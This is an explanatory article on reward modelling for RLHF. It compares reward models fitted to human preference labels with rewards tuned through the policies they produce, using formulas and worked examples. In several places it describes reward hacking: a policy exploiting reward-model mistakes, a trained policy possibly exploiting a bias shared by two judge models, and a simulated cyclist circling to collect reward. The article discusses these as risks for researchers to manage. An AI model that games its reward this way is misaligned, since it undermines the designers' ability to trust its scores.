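# Training Reward Functions for the Policies They Produce Rather Than for Label Accuracy

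## What a reward function does and two ways to train one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behavior, receives scores for it, and changes to get higher scores. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. For a video game, the rule can be to use the game's own points. Nobody knows how to write down a rule for an assistant that answers questions, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to assign the scores. The standard method trains the reward model to match human judgments by giving the higher score to whichever of two answers people preferred. Another method adjusts the reward model until the assistant trained with it behaves well, whether or not the scores still match the human judgments.

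Take the assistant as the running example. A question arrives, the prompt x, and the assistant writes a response y. Its policy, π, is the rule that turns prompts into responses, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y. More generally a policy picks an action a in each situation, or state, s, and the action leads to a next state s′. When an episode has several steps, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is their discounted sum:

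G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. The whole response can count as one action, which makes the return a single score. Alternatively, each token (a word or piece of a word) can count as an action, with the prompt plus the text so far as the state.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the person who wants a task done, Alice, from the system that collects reward, Bob. Alice uses the reward to convey the task to Bob. She judges Bob's behavior by the designer's objective, u, while Bob trains on scores from the training reward, r. The two cannot always be equal, because Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks that no reward function can express if it looks only at the current step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*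 (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that for such a reward to exist, the designer's preferences must satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice plus one about how preferences carry over when the same event precedes two different histories.

Even where r could equal u, it might be hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues note that a reward both defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that help the learner accomplish it.

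### From paired comparisons to a trained assistant

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its modern form. It describes training agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function that fit their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Using a learned reward saved labor because people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

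OpenAI applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to get a starting policy. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs. In the last step, OpenAI trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, using only the reward model for feedback.

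What turns picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

P is the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ as an answer to x; r(x, y) is the score of response y; exp is the exponential function; and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When two answers have equal scores, judges split evenly. A gap of 1 means 73% prefer the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming a noisy judge, who perceives each answer's true score plus a random error and picks the answer that looks higher.

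Fitting then means choosing r so that the recorded picks come out as likely as possible, or equivalently minimizing the loss

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where y⁺ is the response that won a comparison, y⁻ the one that lost, and E the average over all comparisons in the data. The result is a label-fitted reward. Only differences between scores enter the loss. Adding any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone leaves every predicted preference as it was, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves, so a score of 3 means nothing until one knows what other answers to the same question scored.

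Developers mostly grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks as the judges do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, for a given prompt x, as

acc(r) = Pr[sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(g(x, y) − g(x, y′))]

Here y and y′ are a pair of responses drawn from some chosen distribution, Pr is the probability over such draws, sign records only which of the two scores higher (or a tie), and g is the unknown "ground truth" reward that supposedly lies behind the judges' rankings. The choice of distribution matters because, during training, the reward model will score only responses from the policy being trained. On-policy accuracy uses pairs sampled from that policy, whereas public benchmarks use responses from elsewhere. OpenAI's reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on contractors whose labels they had learned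 from and 69.6% on other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a much higher accuracy was hardly possible with those labels. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the two scores are, which matters a good deal in the next step.

That step trains the policy to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

The first term is the average score of the responses y that the policy π gives to the prompts x. The second is the KL penalty, which penalizes π for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the starting policy. For one prompt, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y | x) · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets its weight. The penalty is included because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and a policy that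 strays far from them may get high scores for bad answers. This failure is called reward hacking, in which the score used in training rises while the designer's objective stalls or falls.

The policy that maximizes J has a closed form, which Zeng and colleagues give:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose π₀ gives two answers equal chances and their scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, the same split as among the judges. With β = 0.5 it gives that answer 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always. In practice nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training approximates this policy by sampling answers, scoring them and shifting probability toward the better ones.

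In the OpenAI study, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was carefully prompted.

### Two objectives

Those win rates measure something that the reward model never aimed at. Its loss contains no policy. It would be the same if no assistant were ever trained, and the hope is that good predictions of human picks will lead to a good assistant. Written as a choice of r, the standard recipe is

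choose r to maximize E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

and the alternative is

choose r to maximize u(π_r), where π_r = A(r)

The training procedure A takes a reward r and returns a policy π_r. The formulation goes back to work by Singh and colleagues in 2009, and *STRIDE* (2025), a paper on rewards for humanoid robots, restates it for rewards written as program code. The inner problem is to train a policy on a given reward, and the outer problem is to choose that reward. The reward that results from the outer problem is an outcome-trained reward. Here A is the real training run, with its finite time and data, not an ideal procedure that always finds the best policy. If A were ideal and u could be written as a reward, setting r = u would solve the outer problem.

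A small case shows how the two can part. Say that 60% of judges prefer a careful answer to a breezy one, so the label-fitted gap is about 0.4. With β = 1 and an even start, the best policy is careful 60% of the time. A designer who wants careful answers nearly always would do better with a gap of 4, which brings the figure to 98%. The ranking has not changed, and neither has accuracy. But as a prediction about judges the new gap is plainly wrong: it implies that 98% of them prefer the careful answer. (Cutting β to a tenth would have much the same effect on this question, but it would also sharpen the policy on every other one.)

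Designers often want something other than what their labels record. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the company really cared about. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) calls the general problem objective mismatch, meaning that developers assume a policy's reward-model score will track its results in later evaluations, though nobody has proved that it does.

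The second objective needs a source for u, and an assistant has roughly three candidates. The simplest is a task score. A program can check a sum or run code, and *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model writes reward functions for robots, mostly selects them by a fixed measure of task success. No such program exists for advice on a difficult letter, but people can judge the finished policy afresh, as OpenAI's contractors did. This gets closest to what the designer cares about, but each verdict on a reward then requires a training run and a round of human labor. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that such verdicts are noisy, since they depend on incidental choices in the training run. It also points out that human approval supplies both the labels and the evaluation, so the two will tend to fail together. If people reward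 confident errors when they label, they will probably reward them again when they evaluate.

The remaining candidate for u is a stronger judge model, perhaps with a written rubric. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists such judges beside checking programs and preference reward models as the current sources of reward. A judge model is practical to consult thousands of times, but its scores also come from a trained model, so optimizing the outer problem will exploit its mistakes just as optimizing the inner problem exploits those of r. Whichever u is chosen, "behaves well" means scoring well on a measure that was practical to use.

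### Shaping and distortion

Some differences between r and u do no harm. Suppose the assistant earns a point only when a long derivation ends in the right answer. Early in training this almost never happens, so the assistant has almost nothing to learn from. Shaping adds reward for intermediate steps to guide learning, without implying that those steps are valuable in themselves.

Doing this carelessly changes the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

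Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, for instance an estimate of how near the goal is. For a step from s to s′ by action a, add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is potential-based shaping, and the theorem is that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

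[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first of these terms is zero if the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end. In a task without end, it shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the episode began, not on what the policy did. Every policy's expected return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all the policies, not just which one is best. When the cyclist rides away, it now loses the reward it gained by approaching.

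Ng and colleagues also show that any other transformation, except rescaling the reward by a positive factor, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one knows more about the environment. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions that other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments, though they are not guaranteed to be harmless in all environments.

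For the assistant, let Φ rate the text so far, with γ = 1. The prompt rates 0, a sound first step raises the rating to 0.6, a mistake lowers it to 0.2, and the end of the answer counts as 0. The bonuses are +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to zero, but the learner receives each one at the step that produced it. If the whole response is one action, there are no intermediate steps, and the only potential-based term left is −Φ(x). This term is constant for each prompt, so it is the same f(x) that changes neither the Bradley-Terry predictions nor the best policy under the KL penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't cover widening the gap between two answers from 0.4 to 4, even though this keeps their order.

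The theorem also covers only where training would end up, not how it gets there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grid worlds with a limited view. In the world with lava, a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no detectable gain and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. They also tried a bonus that rewarded approaching the goal without penalizing retreat. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. By their calculation, stepping back and forth between two cells could earn about as much reward as reaching the goal. These are toy worlds, but potentials that are equally safe in theory had very different effects on learning, and an assistant's training is always stopped at some point, possibly before it reaches the endpoint the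 theorem covers.

A difference between r and u that changes which behavior ranks best is a distortion. A developer might add a bonus for each source the assistant cites and think of it as shaping, but if the best-scoring answer is now little more than a list of citations, the bonus is a distortion. The 1999 theorem concerns bonuses added to a known task reward. Its guarantee doesn't extend to a reward model as such, because in RLHF, as Bahrpeyma points out, the learned reward replaces the task reward.

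Distortion is thus the most obvious worry about an outcome-trained reward. The reward may rank the wrong answers highest and still score well on u because the policy did not train long enough to find those answers. A longer run or a more capable assistant might find them.

Hidden shaping is subtler. Part of the score is a learning aid, but nobody has marked which part. Rewards fitted to labels can contain it too. Christiano and colleagues found that training on human feedback beat training on the true reward on some tasks, and suggested that the learned reward might be "better-shaped". *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a specific way to confuse shaping with reward. The optimal advantage of an action is how far it falls short of the best action available, which amounts to the reward plus potential-based shaping, with the best attainable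 return as Φ. The same fitting procedure can learn either the reward or the optimal advantage, and a reader who takes the advantage for the reward will mistake a useful step for a valuable result.

The last worry is losing the record of people's preferences. A reward function fitted to labels shows, if read with some care, which answers people judged better and by how much. Once the outer problem has changed the scores to produce a better assistant, a gap of 4 between two answers may reflect a strong preference, or only the difference needed to make this policy careful.

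## How a reward model is trained through the policy it produces

For a single prompt, a designer can calculate exactly how a change in one score would change the trained assistant. Fix the prompt, so that x drops out of the notation, and suppose that the KL-penalized inner training runs until it has found its best policy. That policy is

π_r(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z as before. The outer problem judges this policy by the expected value of u over all responses:

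U = Σ π_r(y) · u(y)

### The outer gradient for one prompt

Raising the score r(y) makes y more likely. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, it also takes some probability from every answer, in proportion to how likely each one was. The derivative combines both effects:

∂π_r(y′)/∂r(y) = π_r(y′) · [1(y′ = y) − π_r(y)] / β

Here 1(y′ = y) equals 1 when the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by u(y′) and summing over all y′ gives the outer gradient:

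∂U/∂r(y) = π_r(y) · (u(y) − U) / β

An answer's score should go up if the answer is better than the policy's current average and down if it is worse. For a given difference from the average, the score changes more when the policy gives that answer more often.

In this example, the question has three possible answers: one wrong, one passable and one excellent. The example uses β = 1 and a training reward equal to the true values, r = u.

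| | Wrong | Passable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy π₀ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| True value u, also used as r | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trained policy π_r | 0.349 | 0.461 | 0.190 |
| Outer gradient | −0.147 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

The expected value of u is 0.3 before training, and training on r = u raises it to 0.420. The last row is not zero, so the outer problem moves the scores away from the true values. An outer step of size 1 changes the scores to −0.147, 0.537 and 1.110 and raises U to 0.455.

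The outer step is undoing the KL penalty. The inner problem balances u against staying close to π₀, but the outer problem counts only u, so it can gain by exaggerating the differences between scores until the penalty matters less. This process has no stopping point. When the scores are ten times the true values, U is 0.987, and the policy is the same one that training on u with β = 0.1 would have produced. The outer step also exaggerates some differences more than others. In u, the gap between the excellent and passable answers and the gap between the passable and wrong answers are both 0.5. After the outer step, they are 0.573 and 0.684 respectively, partly because the policy rarely gives the excellent answer.

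This is an improvement if u is exactly what the designer wants, because the penalty then only limited how well the policy could do. But if u comes from a judge model that makes mistakes, the penalty also gave some protection against those mistakes, and the outer problem removes that protection even though β hasn't changed.

A designer who wants to keep the penalty can put it into the outer problem too:

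V = U − β · KL(π_r ‖ π₀)

The gradient then becomes

∂V/∂r(y) = π_r(y) · [(u(y) − r(y)) − D] / β

where D is the average of u − r under the trained policy. This is zero for every answer exactly when u − r is the same for every answer. The best reward is therefore r = u plus any constant, and the true values stay put. In the example, the outer step that raised U by 0.035 also raised the divergence by 0.040, so V falls from 0.359 to 0.354. If the outer penalty has some other weight β′, the best reward is (β/β′) · u plus a constant. The size of an outcome-trained reward thus depends on training settings that have nothing to do with how good the answers are.

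The same dependence appears in a problem without human judges. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) look for a reward under which a trained model reproduces a dataset as well as possible. The model is trained to maximize the reward plus λ times the entropy of its output, which measures how random the output is. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, they set the reward to minus a constant times the squared distance from the data, and prove that in one dimension the best constant is λ divided by twice the variance of the data. Doubling λ therefore doubles the best constant, because the reward has to offset a larger bonus for randomness.

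### Answers the policy rarely gives

In practice the reward is a neural network with parameters φ. The gradient for φ is

∂U/∂φ = (1/β) · E[(u(y) − U) · ∂r(y)/∂φ]

with the average taken over answers from the trained policy. A developer can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring each one with u, and changing φ so that the above-average answers get higher scores. Nothing here requires a formula for u, only a verdict on each sampled answer.

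But the samples come from the policy, so an answer it rarely gives has almost no effect on the estimate. Suppose the example had a fourth answer that is worthless (u = 0), that the starting policy gives once in a million times, and that the reward model mistakenly scores 5. After training with β = 1, the policy gives this answer about once in 10,000 times, and its outer gradient is about −0.00004, so outer training would barely correct the mistake. If someone later reuses the reward with β = 0.25, the best policy under that reward gives the worthless answer 98% of the time.

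Because a network's parameters affect many answers at once, a step that improves the scores of common answers also shifts the scores of rare ones. Those scores may become more or less accurate, and there are few samples to check this against. Outcome training has blind spots that depend on the policy, while those of label fitting on a fixed dataset depend on which answers people compared.

### When no formula gives the trained policy

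The calculation so far relied on the closed form for π_r. A real assistant is a network whose parameters θ come out of thousands of small updates, and no formula leads from φ to θ. Changing the reward affects the designer's objective only by way of the trained policy, and the derivative that follows this route is a hypergradient. Let J(θ, φ) be the inner objective and θ*(φ) the policy parameters that maximize it. By the chain rule,

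dU/dφ = (dθ*/dφ) · ∂U/∂θ

The factor ∂U/∂θ is an ordinary policy gradient, which developers know how to estimate. The other factor measures how the finished policy would have differed under a slightly different reward, and it is harder to estimate.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, obtain it from a standard argument. At a maximum the slope of J with respect to θ is zero, and this holds for every φ. Differentiating that condition with respect to φ gives

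dθ*/dφ = −(∂²J/∂φ∂θ) · (∂²J/∂θ²)⁻¹

The mixed derivative measures how much a change in the reward alters the slope of J at the old maximum. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²J/∂θ², measures how sharply J curves there. With a single policy parameter and J = φθ − kθ²/2, the maximum is at θ = φ/k, and the formula correctly gives its derivative with respect to φ as 1/k. A larger k makes the peak sharper, so the maximum moves less when φ changes.

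The Hessian has a row and a column for every policy parameter. For a policy with a billion parameters, it would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up about two million terabytes at two bytes each, and the formula requires inverting it. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) calls this infeasible for language models with billions of parameters and warns that approximations can be arbitrarily bad. Some methods solve a system of equations instead of inverting the whole matrix. Even then, developers have to estimate the second derivatives from sampled behavior, so the estimates are noisy.

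The formula also assumes that inner training has reached a unique maximum. Chakraborty and colleagues instead use the policy found after a fixed number of updates, and in their convergence proof they take the necessary derivatives as given rather than estimating them. If an assistant's training stops early, the hypergradient describes a policy that the developer never gets.

One way to avoid second derivatives is brute force: change the reward slightly, train again and compare. This needs at least one extra training run per comparison and reveals the effect of only one change. A cheaper method trains two policies side by side, as Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, do. One policy trains on r, and the other on r plus a small multiple w of the designer's objective. The reward should rise wherever the second policy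 goes more often than the first. For one prompt, the estimate is

∂U/∂r(y) ≈ [π_w(y) − π_r(y)] / w

where π_w is the policy trained on r + w·u. In the three-answer example, w = 0.1 gives −0.146, 0.034 and 0.112, close to the exact −0.147, 0.037 and 0.110.

The algorithm updates the reward and both policies in the same loop, changing the reward more slowly, so it doesn't have to finish an inner training run before each outer step. It provably converges, but the guaranteed speed depends heavily on the inner problem. With a fixed entropy bonus, halving the target for the squared outer gradient takes about 8 times as many samples. If the bonus shrinks to zero, so that the algorithm solves the original problem, it takes about 1,000 times as many. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need fewer samples in practice.

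An entropy bonus also opens a more direct way around the Hessian, because the best policy then has an exponential form even when an episode has many steps. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the return that the agent can expect after taking the action and λ is the weight of the bonus. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, differentiate this form. If φ affects only the training reward, their result reduces to

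dU/dφ = E[Σ γᵗ · (1/λ) · (∂A(sₜ, aₜ)/∂φ) · Q_u(sₜ, aₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode. The advantage A is how much more return an action brings under the training reward than the policy's actions bring on average in that state. Q_u is the total u the designer can expect from that step on. With one step and a uniform starting policy, this is the one-prompt formula with λ in place of β.

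The resulting algorithm, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent, requires only samples of the trained agent's behavior, and the agent can learn by any method that gets close enough to the best policy. Each outer step still requires training a new agent. When the designer controls that training, Thoma and colleagues reduce the computation by stopping most inner runs early and letting a few, chosen at random, continue for longer. They give the longer runs extra weight to keep the average estimate the same. If a full run takes on the order of K·2ᴷ updates, the average run now takes on the order of K². For K = 10, that is 100 updates instead of roughly 10,000, ignoring constants, though the estimates become noisier.

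*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the exponential form to neural network policies. A network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly, so the hypergradient is approximate, and its error shrinks as the network gets closer to that policy. In the paper's analysis, halving the target takes about 4 times as many samples, compared with 8 times for the best earlier method it lists.

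### What the outer problem measures

All these papers describe their methods as "bilevel", which says only that one optimization problem sits inside another. Whether the method trains a reward on results depends on what the outer problem measures. There are three main possibilities:

- **Labels on fixed data:** predict the judges' picks between pairs collected in advance.
- **Labels on the policy's own data:** predict their picks between pairs sampled from π_r.
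- **Results:** maximize E[u(x, y)] over responses sampled from π_r.

Reward models are usually trained to fit labels on fixed data, and some methods presented as training the reward through the policy do the same. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a bilevel problem in which an inner loop trains policies and an outer loop adjusts a shaping function. But the outer loss is mainly the Bradley-Terry loss on preferred and rejected responses, and the algorithm freezes the shaping function before training any policy, so the policy's results never affect the reward.

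PARL fits the reward model to labels on the policy's own data. Its outer objective could include any score for the policy's behavior, but for RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues use the likelihood of human preferences between pairs of episodes from the trained policy. They criticize earlier work, such as that of Christiano and colleagues, for repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the latest policy but treating each batch as fixed when updating the reward. Changing the reward changes the policy, which changes the pairs that people will compare, and PARL's gradient includes this effect.

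They tested PARL on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers gave preferences according to a known true reward, with some human-like mistakes. PARL came close to the return of an agent trained on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples. In the door task, PARL's robot opened the door, while a robot trained with an earlier method, PEBBLE, got stuck. These results show better behavior, but the true reward entered the outer problem only through the teachers' labels.

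Predicting labels on the policy's own responses is a different goal from making those responses good, and the two conflict in the three-answer example. Suppose the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with u as the true scores. With r = u, the average loss on pairs from the trained policy is about 0.663. A policy that always gave the excellent answer would produce only ties, for which even a perfect reward model has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. A gradient that fully accounts for how the pairs depend on the policy will therefore treat the better policy as worse. Methods that treat each batch as fixed avoid this problem, though they may have other limitations. PARL's good results suggest that this problem need not dominate, at least when the policy still has a lot to learn.

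Saxena and colleagues also use label likelihood on the policy's own data as their outer objective for RLHF, so their method reduces the computation needed for the hypergradient but doesn't train the reward on outcomes. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues use their algorithm with both kinds of objective. To fine-tune a small language model to write happy tweets, they fit preferences between pairs of its own texts. In a 10-by-10 grid world, they score the trained agent directly. The outer problem is to choose where to place a goal, and its objective favors goals near the center and policies that tend to move down and right.

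The policy also affects the reward model, because its responses become training data for the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) gives a formula for how the current policy affects the reward model's later parameters. It argues that if training ignores this influence, the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the process can collapse. It proposes adding a term to the policy's objective to account for the influence.

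### How SAIL removes the reward

For language models there is a way to fit labels on the policy's own data without any hypergradient. Ding and colleagues solve the closed form for the reward instead of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log[π_r(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

In the three-answer example, the log ratios of the trained policy to the starting policy are −0.359, 0.141 and 0.641. Adding log Z (0.359) to each gives the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, so the log ratios equal the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

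Label fitting uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. Substituting the log ratios into the outer objective leaves

maximize E[log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])]

over pairs sampled from π itself. The separate reward has disappeared, and one optimization over the policy replaces the two nested ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* makes the same substitution for fixed data. Sampling the pairs from the policy adds a second term to the gradient, which lowers the probability of responses whose comparisons the policy's implied scores predict badly. This is PARL's effect in another form, and the three-answer conflict applies to it as well.

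Later papers keep this single-level objective and address its weaknesses. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) adds a further KL penalty and gives the first guarantees that training on the objective converges. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) optimizes it for the worst case within a limited range of label errors. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar worst-case approach to rankings of several responses. There, the worst possible ranking is the reverse of the policy's own, so the algorithm can find it by sorting instead of trying every order.

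The same substitution applies to outcome-trained rewards. If the outer problem measures u, replacing the reward with the policy leaves "maximize E[u(x, y)] over π", which is ordinary reinforcement learning on u without a KL penalty. Restoring the penalty in the outer problem gives ordinary RLHF with u as the reward. So if inner training were perfect and the reward could take any form, a developer could get the same policy by training directly on u. Choosing a reward through the policy it produces can help only when one of those conditions fails, or when the reward has some further use, such as scoring responses that would be too expensive to judge with u. Policy Gradient for Reward Design, a method from 2010, was built for agents with limited planning, for example, where inner training is far from perfect.

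### Rewards chosen by results

Thoma and colleagues tested Hyper Policy Gradient Descent on a grid of four connected rooms. An agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, which is in one of two places. The designer wants the agent to pass through a particular cell on the way and can attach penalties of up to 0.2 to the agent's moves, but the penalties also lower the designer's own score. In this incentive problem, the designer is the leader and the agent is the follower. The designer's score, which is the outer objective, depends on where the trained agent goes and how large the penalties are, and it requires no labels.

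All three methods succeeded for the goal where the agent's shortest route already passes through the target cell. Only Hyper Policy Gradient Descent succeeded for the other goal, where the designer has to make the agent take a detour. Of the other two methods, one computed the exact hypergradient from full knowledge of the grid, and the other changed the rewards slightly and compared the results. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the noise in their sampled gradients helped the algorithm escape a poor local solution. The test is small, but it shows that an accurate outer gradient is not enough to find a good reward.

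Language models can search for reward functions without gradients. In *Eureka*, the language model uses the simulated environment's code to write a batch of reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one, keeps the most successful function, and gives the language model a text summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. The model then writes an improved batch.

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, state the goal of such a search as the simplest form of the outer problem, in which the designer's objective is F, a measure of the trained agent's performance. The search can use any reward the language model can write and needs no assumptions about the inner training, but each full training run yields only a score and some diagnostics, whereas a hypergradient gives the direction in which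 to change every parameter. Repeating full training runs is practical for a simulated robot, but much less so for a large assistant.

*Eureka* needs a person to supply F, whereas Cardenoso and Caarls's system, LEARN-Opt, has language models devise the measures of success from a written description of the system and the task. LEARN-Opt matched or beat *Eureka* in their experiments. They also found that the average candidate reward failed, so the search needs several runs to find a good one. Choosing among candidates makes the quality of F more important, and in LEARN-Opt the same kind of model writes both the reward and the measures used to judge it.

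For assistants, the closest counterpart to a reward written as code is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model uses to score responses. In 2026 several papers let the rubric change as the policy trains. They mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards in a way that affects what an outer problem could do. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 therefore lead to practically the same update as 0, 5, 5 and 10, so multiplying every score by ten, which undid the KL penalty in the three-answer example, has almost no effect. A reward tuned through one training algorithm may lose its advantage under another.

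If all the responses in a group get the same score, the group gives GRPO no training signal. *RARE* (2026) addresses this by replacing criteria that no longer separate the policy's responses with new ones that check for remaining differences in quality. The number of criteria and their maximum scores stay fixed, so the total always runs from 0 to 1. The rubric thus adapts to the policy, but a lack of differences between scores triggers the revision, rather than a poor result on u. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also uses GRPO to train the model that writes the rubrics, with a separate reward.

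Other work uses the trained policy to test a finished rubric generator. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes generating rubrics for 2,000 user queries with several methods and training three policies on each set. Its own rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) ran a similar test and found that policies trained on its rubrics improved on the originals by between 3% and 69%, depending on the policy and the measure. In that test, GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses during training and GPT-4.1 judged the finished policies, so if a policy had learned to exploit a bias the two models share, that would have counted as an improvement. Choosing a generator by either paper's results is a coarse way to approach the outer problem, because it compares only a few candidates and uses no gradient.

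## The case for fitting reward models to human judgments

A reward function chosen for the policies it produces can drift away from the human judgments it started from. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, gives an early argument for keeping the reward tied to those judgments. It divides the problem of getting a system to do what its user wants into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. The reward model learns from feedback what the user wants, and reinforcement learning finds a way to do it.

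Separating reward fitting from policy training helps most when something goes wrong. Suppose the assistant gives breezy answers to medical questions. With a label-fitted reward, the developer can score careful and breezy answers to a few hundred such questions and compare the scores with people's preferences. If the reward model wrongly scores the breezy answers higher, the problem lies in the labels or the fitting, and more training would probably make the assistant worse. If it scores the careful answers higher, as people do, the policy has not yet learned to produce the answers that earn high reward. The developer should then train for longer, lower the KL penalty or sample a wider range of answers.

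Comparing scores with human judgments reveals much less about an outcome-trained reward than about one fitted to those judgments. A score that people disagree with may be a mistake, or it may offset some habit of the policy, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

Leike and colleagues illustrate the check with Atari games, where the game's score is the true reward. Rewards learned from people's preferences tracked the score well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The approach assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. If judging is easier, a reward model should also be easier to understand and debug than a policy.

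They allow an exception for cases where even a correct reward can produce a bad policy, for example because the rewards are too sparse or training stops too early. The reward might then have to be "tailored to the agent's specific shortcomings". A defender of label fitting can accept this but leave the fitted scores alone and adjust β, the length of training or a separate shaping term instead.

### Scores as predictions

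Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two label-fitted scores predicts what share of judges will prefer the higher-scored response. A gap of 1, for example, predicts 73%. A developer could test this by collecting 1,000 new pairs with a gap of about 1 and asking a new judge which response they prefer in each. If the prediction is right, the higher-scored response should win about 731 times, and chance alone will rarely move that count by more than 30. If it wins only 620 times, the reward model is overconfident. A preference rate of 62% corresponds to a gap of 0.49, so the gaps on pairs like these should be about half as large, and the developer can correct them without training a policy.

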